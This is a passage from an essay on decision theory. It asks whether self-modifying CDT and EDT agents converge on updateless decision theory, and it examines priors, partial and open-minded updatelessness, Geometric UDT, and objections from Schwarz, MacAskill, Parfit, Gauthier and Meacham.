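*Disentangling four motivations* also considers an intermediate case in which Omega makes its prediction before the rewrite, but the agent meets Omega only afterwards. A CDT agent that has not seen the coin by seven treats the prediction as fixed. Installing a program that pays would therefore give it a 50% chance of losing $100 and no chance of gaining anything, so it installs one that refuses. An EDT agent in the same position can still install a program that pays, because doing so is evidence that Omega predicted payment. In these problems,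 then, EDT's successor differs from UDT only in how it treats facts the agent had already learned when it rewrote itself. CDT's successor also disregards predictions that the rewrite could not have caused, even if the agent knew nothing about them.

This table, like the earlier one, assumes that no agent suspects it is in a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes how that suspicion could lead a CDT agent to take one box without rewriting itself. If the agent is the predictor's simulation, its choice causes the real box to be full or empty, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more than taking both. If it is the real agent, taking both is worth $1,000 more. So it should take one box if it thinks the chance that it is the simulation is more than about one in a thousand, assuming that a simulated agent would care about the real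 agent's winnings.

That assumption may fail. *Disentangling four motivations* gives the example of an agent that wants paperclips. Omega could predict its choice by simulating an agent that reasons the same way but wants staplers, which would have no reason to help produce paperclips. This is mainly a problem for CDT agents. A predictor might also use a simplified simulation that doesn't always give the same answer as the agent.

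### Updatelessness as self-modification

One proposal from forum discussions treats updatelessness and self-modification as the same thing. It addresses the problem that a UDT agent might compute the millionth digit of π while searching for the best policy, even if nobody tells it the digit. Under the proposal, the agent uses a small, fixed amount of computation to choose a policy, which then prescribes how to act on the results of harder calculations. Because the policy is itself a program, the limited agent is in effect choosing what program to run once it has more computing power. An agent that rewrites itself and then gains computing power makes the same choice.

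If this is right, any agent that gains computing power and can rewrite itself will become updateless in some sense. But the proposal doesn't specify which decision theory the limited agent uses to choose its policy. A limited CDT agent would write the exception for old predictions and a limited EDT agent would not, so the proposal supports convergence on a way of deciding, but the agents may still act differently.

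The proposal's author found successor theories unsatisfying because it is hard to work out what an agent would turn itself into, and because anyone with a good reason to favour the result should be able to state that reason without mentioning the original theory. A commenter replied that if we trust a theory's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't trust them, we have a problem anyway. This reply is reasonable for someone who already trusts CDT, but it gives a critic of CDT no reason to trust its successor.

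Another commenter objected that the successor's values are still wrong, because they ignore counterfactuals that don't lie in the future of the rewrite. An agent that rewrites itself before a coin toss keeps caring about both outcomes after seeing one, but an agent that has already seen tails can't make itself care about heads again by rewriting. The commenter concluded that an agent's values have to cover counterfactual worlds from the start, and that preserving its values is not enough. Under this proposal, an agent's instances in different situations would share a fixed definition of values, but could use different decision algorithms and would coordinate as unrelated agents do. The commenter said they were confused about how to make this work.

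*Disentangling four motivations* discusses agents with values of this kind. If an agent cares about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads, perhaps because it thinks that world exists too, it may have a reason to pay Omega even if it had no chance to commit beforehand. An orthodox CDT agent doesn't have this reason, because handing over $100 in one world causes nothing in the other. An agent can act like a UDT agent because it changed its program or because it cares about other worlds, but these two routes lead to different behaviour when the coin has already landed.

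### Many stable theories

Each successor is reflectively stable for the same reason that a UDT agent is. At seven o'clock, the CDT agent ranked all its policies by their causal results from that moment on, and its successor keeps to that ranking whatever it observes later. According to Arbital, if the successor writes further programs, they will all keep checking whether a predictor's knowledge of them came from the original rewrite or from before it.

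Suppose two CDT agents have the same program and the same goals, but one rewrites itself on Monday and the other on Wednesday. On Tuesday, a predictor reads both programs and fills a box for each. The Monday agent takes one box, while the Wednesday agent takes both because its rewrite came too late to affect the prediction. If someone offers on Thursday to make the two agents alike, both decline. The Monday agent still ranks policies as it did before the prediction, and the Wednesday agent sees no benefit in giving up $1,000.

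The timing can matter for EDT agents too, as another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples shows. An AI that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and she predicts that the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't, she sends it a message that asks for $100 million and explains all this. Once an EDT agent has received the message, paying is evidence that there is no scandal and refusing is evidence that there is one, so it pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million.

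If an EDT agent rewrites itself only after the message arrives, its successor pays. If it rewrites itself before any message arrives, it compares whole policies, and its successor refuses. A policy of paying loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is one, an average of $100.2 million. A policy of refusing loses only the $150 million from a possible scandal, an average of $0.6 million. A CDT agent refuses whenever it gets the message, because paying can't prevent a scandal.

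Some differences would remain even if every agent rewrote itself as soon as it existed. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* uses "updateless" for any theory that results from having another theory choose a policy at the agent's birth. On this definition, updateless CDT and updateless EDT are different theories. According to the post, CDT correctly solves its version of the smoking lesion problem and updateless EDT does not. Early rewriting also can't help a CDT agent against a predictor who studied its design before anyone built it, because the prediction is already in the agent's causal past by the time the agent exists.

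Many decision theories are therefore reflectively stable, and which one an agent ends up with depends on the theory it started with, when it rewrote itself, and what it believed at the time. UDT with an early prior is one of these stable theories, but many of the others disagree with it. Under the argument for convergence, CDT and EDT agents have a reason to choose a policy and keep to it, but not to choose the policy they would have chosen from some earlier point of view, so a CDT agent that has already rewritten itself has no reason to move closer to UDT.

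### Stable agents that still defect

These successors don't necessarily avoid wasteful conflicts either. Suppose two teams each build a CDT agent, and the agents will meet once in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each can rewrite itself beforehand, but neither can read the other's program or learn what the other has installed. Neither agent's choice of program can then affect the other's move, so each expects to get one unit more by installing a defector than by installing a cooperator, just as it would by defecting itself. Both install defectors, and each gets 1.

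The agent in Soares and Fallenstein's example could do better because it rewrote itself before it was copied, so the rewrite caused both players to cooperate. Two separately built agents have no such common cause under their control. Even if both teams worked from the same published design, the similarity between their agents would predate either rewrite, and a CDT agent would treat it as irrelevant. But if each agent could read the other's program, its choice of program might influence the other's move, and this calculation would no longer apply.

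EDT agents in the same position might cooperate, depending on how similar they think they are. Let r be the probability that the opponent installs the same kind of program as the agent, whether that is a cooperator or a defector. Installing a cooperator is then worth 2r, and installing a defector is worth r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r, so an EDT agent cooperates if r is above 0.75. If r is 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2. If the agents' designs have little in common and r is 0.5, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2, so both defect.

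The two CDT successors are still reflectively stable. Each would accept an offer to turn both of them into cooperators at once, but neither would become a cooperator alone.

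## Is there one updateless theory to converge on?

Even if every agent adopted UDT, they might act differently, because UDT requires a fixed prior but doesn't specify which one. The earlier example of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, showed that whether an agent pays Omega can depend on its beliefs about whom it will meet. It can also depend on the agent's beliefs about the coin.

### Two agents with different priors

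Suppose an agent's prior gives heads a probability of h. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying then has an expected value, in dollars, of

10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100,

while refusing is worth nothing. The two policies break even when h is 1/101, or slightly less than 1%.

Agent A believes the coin is fair, so it values paying at $4,950. Agent B suspects Omega uses a coin weighted towards tails and gives heads a probability of 0.005, so it values paying at −$49.50. When the coin lands tails, A pays and B refuses, though both follow UDT without error. Each would decline a pill that gave it the other's prior, because A expects the pill to cost it $4,950 and B expects it to cost $49.50. The self-endorsement theorem of Demski and colleagues covers both agents, since it doesn't require a prior to be accurate.

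The agents might try to settle the matter by using Omega's odds. A commenter on Demski's forum post *Two Types of Updatelessness* proposed something similar, in which the agent models how Omega chose the bet. Demski objected that UDT's stability depends on the agent using its own prior. Using Omega's odds would also commit the agent to bad bets, such as giving up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world it had always considered incredibly unlikely, just because Omega considered that world likely. He was less sure about cases where Omega simulates a version of the agent with altered beliefs, because the two versions might then gain by cooperating.

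### Partly updateless theories

Agents can also differ in which observations they ignore, as Martín Soto discusses in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). If an agent could learn three facts, there are eight sets of facts it might ignore, from none to all three, and each gives a different theory. These theories can't all be ranked by how updateless they are. For example, one that ignores only coin tosses is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the weather.

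Soto argues that only the fully updateless theory is dynamically stable, meaning that an agent using it never needs to commit itself in advance. An agent that ignores coin tosses but updates on the weather will pay Omega. Suppose another predictor then offers this agent a deal. If it rains tomorrow, she will ask for $100. If it stays dry, she will give the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid in the rain. If the agent thinks rain is as likely as not, it will want to commit tonight to paying, but if it rains tomorrow, it will prefer to keep its money. CDT and EDT agents have the same conflict over the coin, and a predictor could create it with any fact that an agent updates on.

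However, the argument covers all possible problems, and an agent only needs to handle those it might face. If it is certain that nobody will ever base such a bargain on the weather, it loses nothing by updating on the weather and has no reason to stop. So a partly updateless agent can be content to keep its theory, depending on which problems it expects to face.

According to Soto, an agent may have to give up using what it learns in order to be fully stable. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because its policy can prescribe the best response to anything it might learn. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent must decide in advance which of its acts will depend on which facts. If an act depends on a fact, the agent can respond well to that fact, but anyone who can predict the response may exploit it. Whether the benefit is worth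 the risk depends on the agent's prior, and Soto sees no rule that settles the question for every prior.

It doesn't help to learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on the facts and the agent would already have updated on them. This would not be a problem if the agent could list every situation in which a fact might matter. An agent that expected only a quiz question about the weather and a weather-based mugging could use the forecast in the quiz and ignore it in the mugging. Real agents can't draw up such a list, because they will face some situations they have never imagined.

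### A commitment made under a bad prior

A version of the game of Chicken from Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) shows how much a bad prior can hurt an agent. Two drivers, Alice and an opponent, can each dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. He moves first, but he can predict her policy perfectly and picks his best response to it, so he dares if she would swerve on seeing him dare, and swerves if she would dare regardless.

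There may also be "crazy" drivers, who dare regardless of Alice's policy. If her prior probability of meeting one is c, always daring is worth −10c and swerving when the other driver dares is worth −1. So she should commit to daring if c is below one tenth.

Suppose Alice sets c at 1% and commits, but half of the drivers she will meet are in fact crazy:

| Alice's policy | Against an ordinary driver | Against a crazy driver | Average by her prior | Actual average |
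|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −0.1 | −5 |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When Alice sees a driver dare, she can work out that he is crazy, since an ordinary driver would have predicted her policy and swerved. She knows she is about to crash and would save 9 units by swerving. As a UDT agent, she drives on anyway, because the policy that leads to this crash is still better under her prior. An updateful Alice would swerve and lose only 1, but ordinary drivers would predict this and dare too, so she would lose 1 to each of them.

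Alice could look for a policy that uses evidence. Suppose every crazy driver has a warning light on his car, and a fraction f of ordinary drivers can fake one. If she swerves only for drivers with a light, she loses 1 to each crazy driver and each faker, so her average loss under her 1% prior is 0.01 + 0.99f. If she ignores the lights and always dares, her average loss is 0.1. Heeding the lights is therefore better only if f is below one eleventh. An Alice who expects 5% of ordinary drivers to be fakers heeds the lights, while one who expects 20% ignores them and keeps crashing into crazy drivers, even though both follow UDT and know what the light means.

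Competition might favour some level of updatelessness even if logic doesn't, but it is unclear which. Soto compares fully updateless agents to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. These gamblers stake everything on each favourable bet and eventually go broke, while Kelly bettors, who stake only the fraction of their wealth that maximises its long-run growth, tend to survive. Updateful agents might outlast updateless ones in the same way, but they might also lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is larger. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent AI systems would converge on the same level.

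### Gains that don't depend on the prior

Some of UDT's recommendations are much less sensitive to the prior than others. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes "all-upside" cases, where ignoring an observation or a calculation benefits the agent in the situation it is in, from "mixed-upside" cases, where it benefits the agent in some possible worlds and harms it in others.

His all-upside example is a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. An agent that uses the prediction will take both boxes, whatever the prediction is. The predictor can foresee this, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that ignores the prediction and takes only box B gets $1,000,000. This comparison doesn't depend on probabilities, so UDT agents with very different priors can agree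 about it.

Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case. The agent that pays on tails is $100 poorer, and the benefit goes to a version of it that saw heads, which it no longer believes exists. Whether this is a good trade depends entirely on the prior, as agents A and B show. One commenter thought that the benefit goes to other possible selves in both this problem and Agent Simulates Predictor. He thought the difference was that in Agent Simulates Predictor, a different choice would have prevented the agent's situation from arising, whereas the agent that sees tails exists whatever it does. Demski accepted this and restated his distinction in the same terms. Both kinds of choice rule out possible worlds, but doing so is certain to be an improvement in all-upside cases and is a gamble in mixed-upside ones.

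The case for convergence is therefore better when restricted to all-upside problems. Demski notes that one can construct theories whose agents ignore information only in those problems, so agents might converge on one of them and keep refusing counterfactual muggers. But such a theory wouldn't be reflectively stable, since its agents, like CDT and EDT agents, would want to rewrite themselves before meeting Omega. Another commenter concluded that reflective consistency forces full updatelessness and that theories without it aren't worth studying. Demski replied that full updatelessness may be incompatible with good reasoning about mathematical uncertainty, in which case agents would have to get stability some other way or do without it.

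### Revising the prior

Macé and colleagues proposed a softer version of UDT for agents that are unaware of some possibilities, meaning they have never conceived of them and so give them no probability. Someone learning a board game, for example, may be unaware of a crucial rule. A "closed-minded" updateless agent ignores any possibility it hadn't conceived of when it committed. An "open-minded" one revises its prior when it conceives of a new possibility, then switches to the policy that looks best under the revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

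This is different from updating on evidence. Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy drivers, so she plans always to dare. Then she sees a driver dare and realizes he might be crazy. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she would have given to crazy drivers at the outset, had she thought of them. If she considers ordinary and crazy drivers equally likely, she sets c at one half, which is above one tenth, so she swerves and loses only 1. A closed-minded Alice still dares, and loses 10 if the driver is crazy.

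Open-mindedness makes Alice exploitable. An ordinary driver who can predict all this will dare to make her consider that drivers may be crazy. She then swerves and loses 1, whereas he would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no agent can both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They prefer the exploitable version, but they also define one that keeps its old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable. In this game, that agent always dares, even after it has come to think that half of all drivers may be crazy.

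Open-minded agents may also want to change their theory, which is the weakness UDT was supposed to remove. For example, other agents may find it easier to simulate a closed-minded policy, which would make it a more effective commitment. The definition also leaves open how to choose the revised prior. Alice might reason about how evolution would have shaped other drivers and conclude that only one in twenty would be crazy. She would then keep daring, so two open-minded agents who think of the same new possibility can still end up with opposite policies.

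Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) suggests a larger departure from the original theory. Every week, Omega asks for $100 based on the same coin toss and says it would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. A UDT agent's calculation never changes, so it never stops paying. After 100 weeks it has given away $10,000 because of a toss whose result it has known all along. Demski considers a principle under which the agent eventually updates on every fact, so at some point it treats the toss as settled and stops paying.

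Such an agent is not stable, because before the toss it can foresee that it will stop paying, and it would prefer to bind itself to continue. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection. One of Demski's replies was that nobody had proved UDT stable either, but the theorem he published with Hsia and Rapoport the following year weakens that reply. His other reply is that an agent whose prior gives weight to many strange possibilities will probably rewrite itself anyway because of its ignorance.

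### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski also considers an agent that settles on a compromise between possible worlds. Suppose it has $500, and Omega will visit five times, always on the basis of the same toss. The agent decides in advance how often to pay:

| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
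| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

A UDT agent that thinks the coin is fair pays all five times, because that gives the highest average wealth. An agent that maximises the product of its wealth in the heads world and its wealth in the tails world pays twice. This second rule is the Nash bargaining solution with the two worlds as the parties. The solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement, which Demski assumes is nothing.

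*Geometric UDT* (2025), also by Demski, turns this idea into a decision theory. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses, which may concern what it ought to value. Its fallback is the policy an updateful agent would follow. It considers only policies that do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis, and chooses the one that maximises the product of the gains. This policy is Pareto optimal across the agent's own hypotheses, but two such agents can still reach a wasteful outcome when they meet.

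In Demski's example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will soon observe which is true. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis applies only to the world where it is true, UDT gives the sensible answer, which is to make whatever people turn out to value. That policy averages 95, while always making rainbows averages 50.

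The answer changes if people, whatever they value, care equally about what happens in both possible worlds. Always making rainbows then averages 100, because it is worth 200 if people value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies, while adapting to what they value still averages 95. So a UDT agent makes rainbows even after observing that people want puppies. A Geometric UDT agent doesn't, because this would reduce the value under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0. No policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, so the agent makes whatever people turn out to value.

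Geometric UDT gives up optimality under the agent's own prior, averaging 95 in this example when 100 was available. One commenter thought this was a mistake, arguing that if people care equally about both worlds whatever they value, there is no point in finding out which world they live in, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski answered that this would be right if the even odds expressed how much people care about each thing. But if the odds express ignorance about what people truly value, always making rainbows risks giving them nothing they want, while Geometric UDT guarantees that they do at least as well as they would with an updateful agent.

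Demski acknowledges that the theory also breaks down when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is then an equal loss for the other, so both gains must be zero, which makes the product zero. The agent therefore has no reason to abandon its fallback for a policy that helps all the other hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an opposite, no policy improves on the fallback.

Geometric UDT has more free parameters than UDT, because the agent also needs a fallback and a way to divide its prior into hypotheses. An agent with a single hypothesis maximises expected utility and pays the counterfactual mugger, like any UDT agent that thinks the coin is fair. If it treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses, it refuses, because paying costs the tails hypothesis $100 and brings it nothing. The choice of fallback can matter just as much. In the example with five visits, the agent paid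 twice because each world would get nothing without an agreement. If the fallback were to refuse every time and keep the $500, any payment would leave the tails world worse off, so the agent would never pay.

### Is every prior subjective?

A defender of UDT can reply that every Bayesian theory leaves the choice of prior to the agent. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post illustrated this with an updateful agent that never eats apples because it is confident, for no good reason, that a god rewards people after death for not eating them. The commenter asked why a strange prior should be a worse problem for UDT than for updateful theories.

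Demski agreed that the point was important, but thought UDT was considerably worse off. In his example, an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to Earth and a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who reward the agent if its policy is to refuse counterfactual muggers. If the reward is worth R, refusing is worth R/2 and paying is worth $4,950/2, so a UDT agent refuses whenever R is more than $4,950. An updateful agent that finds itself on Earth stops caring about the lizards, but a UDT agent that is equally sure it is on Earth still takes them into account when choosing its policy. Evidence can also make an updateful agent doubt the god who dislikes apples, while nothing a UDT agent observes reduces the weight it gives the lizards.

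Another commenter pointed out that the lizards matter only if the prior gives them more weight than it gives creatures that punish what the lizards reward. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, though he doubted that everything would cancel out.

If agents A and B had been EDT agents, they would have disagreed about the odds before the toss, but both would have refused to pay once they saw tails. Updateful agents with different priors often come to agree as they share evidence, provided that none of them began by ruling out the truth. UDT agents can also come to act alike in problems such as Dai's urn, where not updating makes no difference. In counterfactual mugging, though, they may keep acting differently however much evidence they share. So the reply shows that UDT isn't alone in needing a prior, but it doesn't rescue the claim that there is one endpoint, because the mixed-upside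 problems that set UDT apart are the ones where differences between priors last.

The commenter who brought up the apples wasn't convinced that priors are subjective, and thought philosophers might work out what they should be. If there is a correct prior, UDT with that prior would be a natural endpoint. But the stability argument gives other UDT agents no reason to adopt it, since each already has the policy that is best under its own prior. They could still reach it through a policy of deferring to whatever prior philosophers eventually recommend. As Demski observes, Alice can believe Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. But all UDT agents would converge this way only if that policy looked best under each agent's original prior.

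## Does endorsing itself make a decision theory rational?

An agent can have good reason to adopt and keep a decision theory that is wrong about which acts are rational. This is philosophers' main objection to UDT and FDT. They accept that becoming someone who refuses blackmail can be beneficial, but think such a person may later act irrationally by refusing.

### Blackmail

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin him if it came out. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and she rarely blackmails people who would refuse. The victim is certain he will never face anything similar again, so refusing would not deter anyone.

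A CDT agent pays, whereas a UDT agent's choice depends on how reliable it thinks the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin would cost $1 million and she misjudges a fraction ε of her targets. A policy of paying costs $1 × (1 − ε) on average, and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × ε, so a UDT agent refuses if it thinks ε is below about one in a million. It then refuses even when she has misjudged it, and loses $1 million when it could have paid $1.

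Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. But Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

Schwarz also grants that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life would care how often people tried to blackmail it. But the engineer could give a CDT agent a sense of pride, so that it would rather expose the blackmailer and suffer for it than submit. For such an agent, refusing has the best effects. Similarly, a CDT agent that cares as much about its copy's payoff as its own will cooperate with the copy. Schwarz would build such an agent for a world like ours. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

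MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) makes the objection more general. We can evaluate characters, rules and ways of making decisions as well as acts, and the best act need not come from the best character, rule or way of deciding. In chess, checkmate wins the game, but a player who wants to win does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to each thing we evaluate. The right act in a prisoner's dilemma is then to defect, but the right sort of person to be may be a cooperator, for instance if other people can tell who cooperates. In that case, the cooperator's act is still irrational, but it comes from a disposition that is rational to have.

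### Parfit and Gauthier

Derek Parfit gave this idea its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him irrational for a while. The robber sees that threats no longer work on the man, so he has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

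Parfit called a theory self-effacing if everyone who followed it would have to make themselves believe some other theory. He didn't think this showed that a theory was false, since a true belief can be bad for the person who holds it. A causal decision theorist can say the same about CDT agents that rewrite themselves. These agents have found that using CDT leaves them worse off, but they haven't found a mistake in what it implies about acts.

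David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), defending a theory that Schwarz considers a close relative of FDT. Gauthier compared people who always do what is best for them at the time with "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. If people can read one another's dispositions well enough, constrained maximisers do better, because others will cooperate with them. Gauthier concluded that the disposition is rational and that the acts expressing it are too, even when defecting would be better for the agent.

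Parfit replied with a case about threats. A man has good reason to make himself ignore all threats, because people who notice that he ignores them will stop threatening him. Then a woman who always carries out her threats, and who hasn't noticed this, says she will blow them both up unless he obeys. On Gauthier's view it is rational for him to ignore her, though he knows it will kill him.

Gauthier later narrowed his view in "Assure and Threaten" (1994). He argued, roughly, that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Parfit's hitchhiker should therefore pay the driver, as UDT also implies, because without a plan to pay he would have died in the desert. But an agent that sees tails in counterfactual mugging should keep its $100, contrary to UDT, because it would still have the money if it had never planned to pay.

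### A bomb in the box

MacAskill thinks any decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain of its circumstances and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. He uses the following case to show that FDT violates this principle.

An agent has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that it would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. According to her note, she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever reward it for its disposition.

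CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent takes Left, knowing that it will burn. A UDT agent whose policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb will almost certainly lose $100, but one whose policy is to take Left regardless loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake. So a UDT agent also takes Left if it would rather run a one in 10²⁴ risk of burning to death than pay $100.

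This assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb. One commenter on MacAskill's essay noted that if the simulated agent saw an empty box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. An agent with that policy finds a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake, and it then pays the $100. So the case counts against UDT only if the predictor based her prediction on how the agent would respond to a bomb.

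In another comment, Demski defended taking Left by pointing out that it is optimal under the probabilities MacAskill uses to describe the problem. The tiny error rate implies that the agent could have been in other situations, and Demski thinks those should count in the evaluation. MacAskill describes the choice after the agent has seen the bomb, when it knows that the other situations didn't occur. They agree about how often each policy leads to each result, but disagree about whether that frequency matters to someone looking at the bomb.

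Schwarz gives a case that the appeal to good dispositions doesn't cover. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and probably followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. He follows FDT and has children, because FDT agents evaluate an output of the procedure they share with their fathers. An engineer building this man would have no reason to give him such a disposition, because it can't affect what his father did. A UDT agent would also have children if its prior dated from before it knew that it existed and it thought its father had run the same algorithm.

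### Agents who cannot bind themselves

Another way to defend CDT and EDT is to blame an agent's losses on its inability to commit itself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss puzzles with infinitely many choices. In one, called Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Each piece is worth its fraction of a unit to her. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10 units.

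Suppose Eve thinks her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choices about the others. Taking any single piece can't change whether she takes finitely many, so taking it is always better. She takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she could commit to taking only the first hundred pieces, which would give her nearly the whole apple and let her stay in Eden.

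Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rational and that she gets into trouble because she cannot bind herself. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper on the puzzle, adds that agents like Eve are open to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect. A money pump is a series of trades that each look good but together leave the agent worse off.

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns this defence into a general "Binding Principle", under which a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. The principle would help EDT more than CDT. An EDT agent facing the transparent boxes could bind itself, before looking, to take one box, so the principle would excuse its failure there. But if a predictor made her prediction before a CDT agent was born, the agent would take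 both boxes however well it could bind itself.

In a case Meacham takes from Arntzenius, an EDT agent loses money even though no predictor rewards or punishes its disposition. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. The agent must bet on every game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet. If the EDT agent hears that it will win, it prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if it hears that it will lose, it prefers losing $1 to losing $2. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictions, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7. An EDT agent that could bind itself before hearing the predictions would also bet on the Yankees, and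 a UDT agent does so without binding itself.

Binding also affects whether a theory endorses itself. Meacham calls a decision rule self-recommending if the behaviour of agents who follow it is among the best by the rule's own standard. To make the test fair, he considers only agents who expect to keep their values, update in the standard way and go on following the rule. EDT still fails the test in the transparent boxes case, and CDT fails it in Satan's Apple. Each would pass if the agent could bind itself.

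Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because an agent that can bind itself is in a different situation, with more options. An omniscient agent would avoid the harm too, but that doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice. He thinks the appeal to binding would be a plausible excuse if no theory could do better without it, but he offers one that can.

### Meacham's rule

Meacham calls a function from decision problems to acts a "comprehensive strategy". By a decision problem, he means an agent's current probabilities, its utilities and its available acts. The committal expected utility of a comprehensive strategy CS is

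CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ), summed over all worlds wᵢ.

Here iu(wᵢ) is the agent's initial utility for world wᵢ, and ic(wᵢ : CS) is the initial probability it assigns to wᵢ, supposing it follows CS. This probability is a conditional probability in the evidential version and reflects what following CS would bring about in the causal version. The agent should then perform "the act picked out by a comprehensive strategy which maximizes committal expected utility".

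The agent does what it would have bound itself to do at the start, had it been able to. It need not have made a commitment or even thought about the problem. Meacham contrasts this with Gauthier's theory, which requires an actual earlier commitment. Meacham's rule can therefore apply to counterfactual mugging, where the agent gets no warning.

Meacham's rule closely resembles UDT. Both rank whole policies by an early prior, and both let an agent's acts depend on what it has learned. But the causal version of Meacham's rule gives the same results as a CDT agent that rewrites itself at birth, so it recommends taking both boxes if the prediction came before the agent's birth. The evidential version recommends taking one box. Meacham's rule also lacks Dai's idea that an agent chooses the output of every copy of its program.

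Meacham leaves open whose initial probabilities to use. They could be the first ones the agent actually had, the ones it ought to have had without any evidence, or those of an ideal subject in its position. The choice can matter a lot, as in the earlier example of agents A and B, who disagree about the bias of Omega's coin. Meacham also describes a variant for agents that don't know their initial probabilities. Such an agent averages over the possibilities, weighted by its current probabilities, and uses its current utilities. If it thinks it is equally likely to have started with A's prior or B's, it values a policy of paying Omega at ($4,950 − $49.50)/2, or about $2,450, so it pays.

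Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by its initial probabilities rather than its current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current probabilities, the question assumes the standard in dispute. If they are asking why anyone should believe his rule, he answers that it matches our intuitions in cases such as Satan's Apple.

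That answer makes the rule depend on intuitions about cases, and Meacham admits that some of them go against it. The evidential version recommends leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. Both versions also recommend that an alcoholic go to a bar she enjoys, even though she expects to start drinking there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the rule ranks strategies as if she would stick to them. A UDT agent makes the same mistake if it wrongly assumes that its policy will control a later act. Meacham therefore claims only that the failures of CDT and EDT count against them, and allows that one of them may still be the best theory overall.

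### Decision points and decision problems

MacAskill's distinction suggests a compromise in which UDT is about policies and CDT or EDT is about acts, so they don't conflict. Demski has argued against this. He thinks philosophers often describe a choice too narrowly to test a decision theory.

They usually describe what Demski calls a decision point, which is an agent's beliefs, values and available acts at one moment. A decision procedure is a function from decision points to acts. Demski uses "decision problem" for something larger than Meacham does: a function, possibly with some randomness, that takes a decision procedure and returns a world. That world can depend on what the procedure outputs at several decision points, including some that a predictor only imagines. It can't depend on the procedure's code, so a decision problem can't penalize an agent merely for using UDT.

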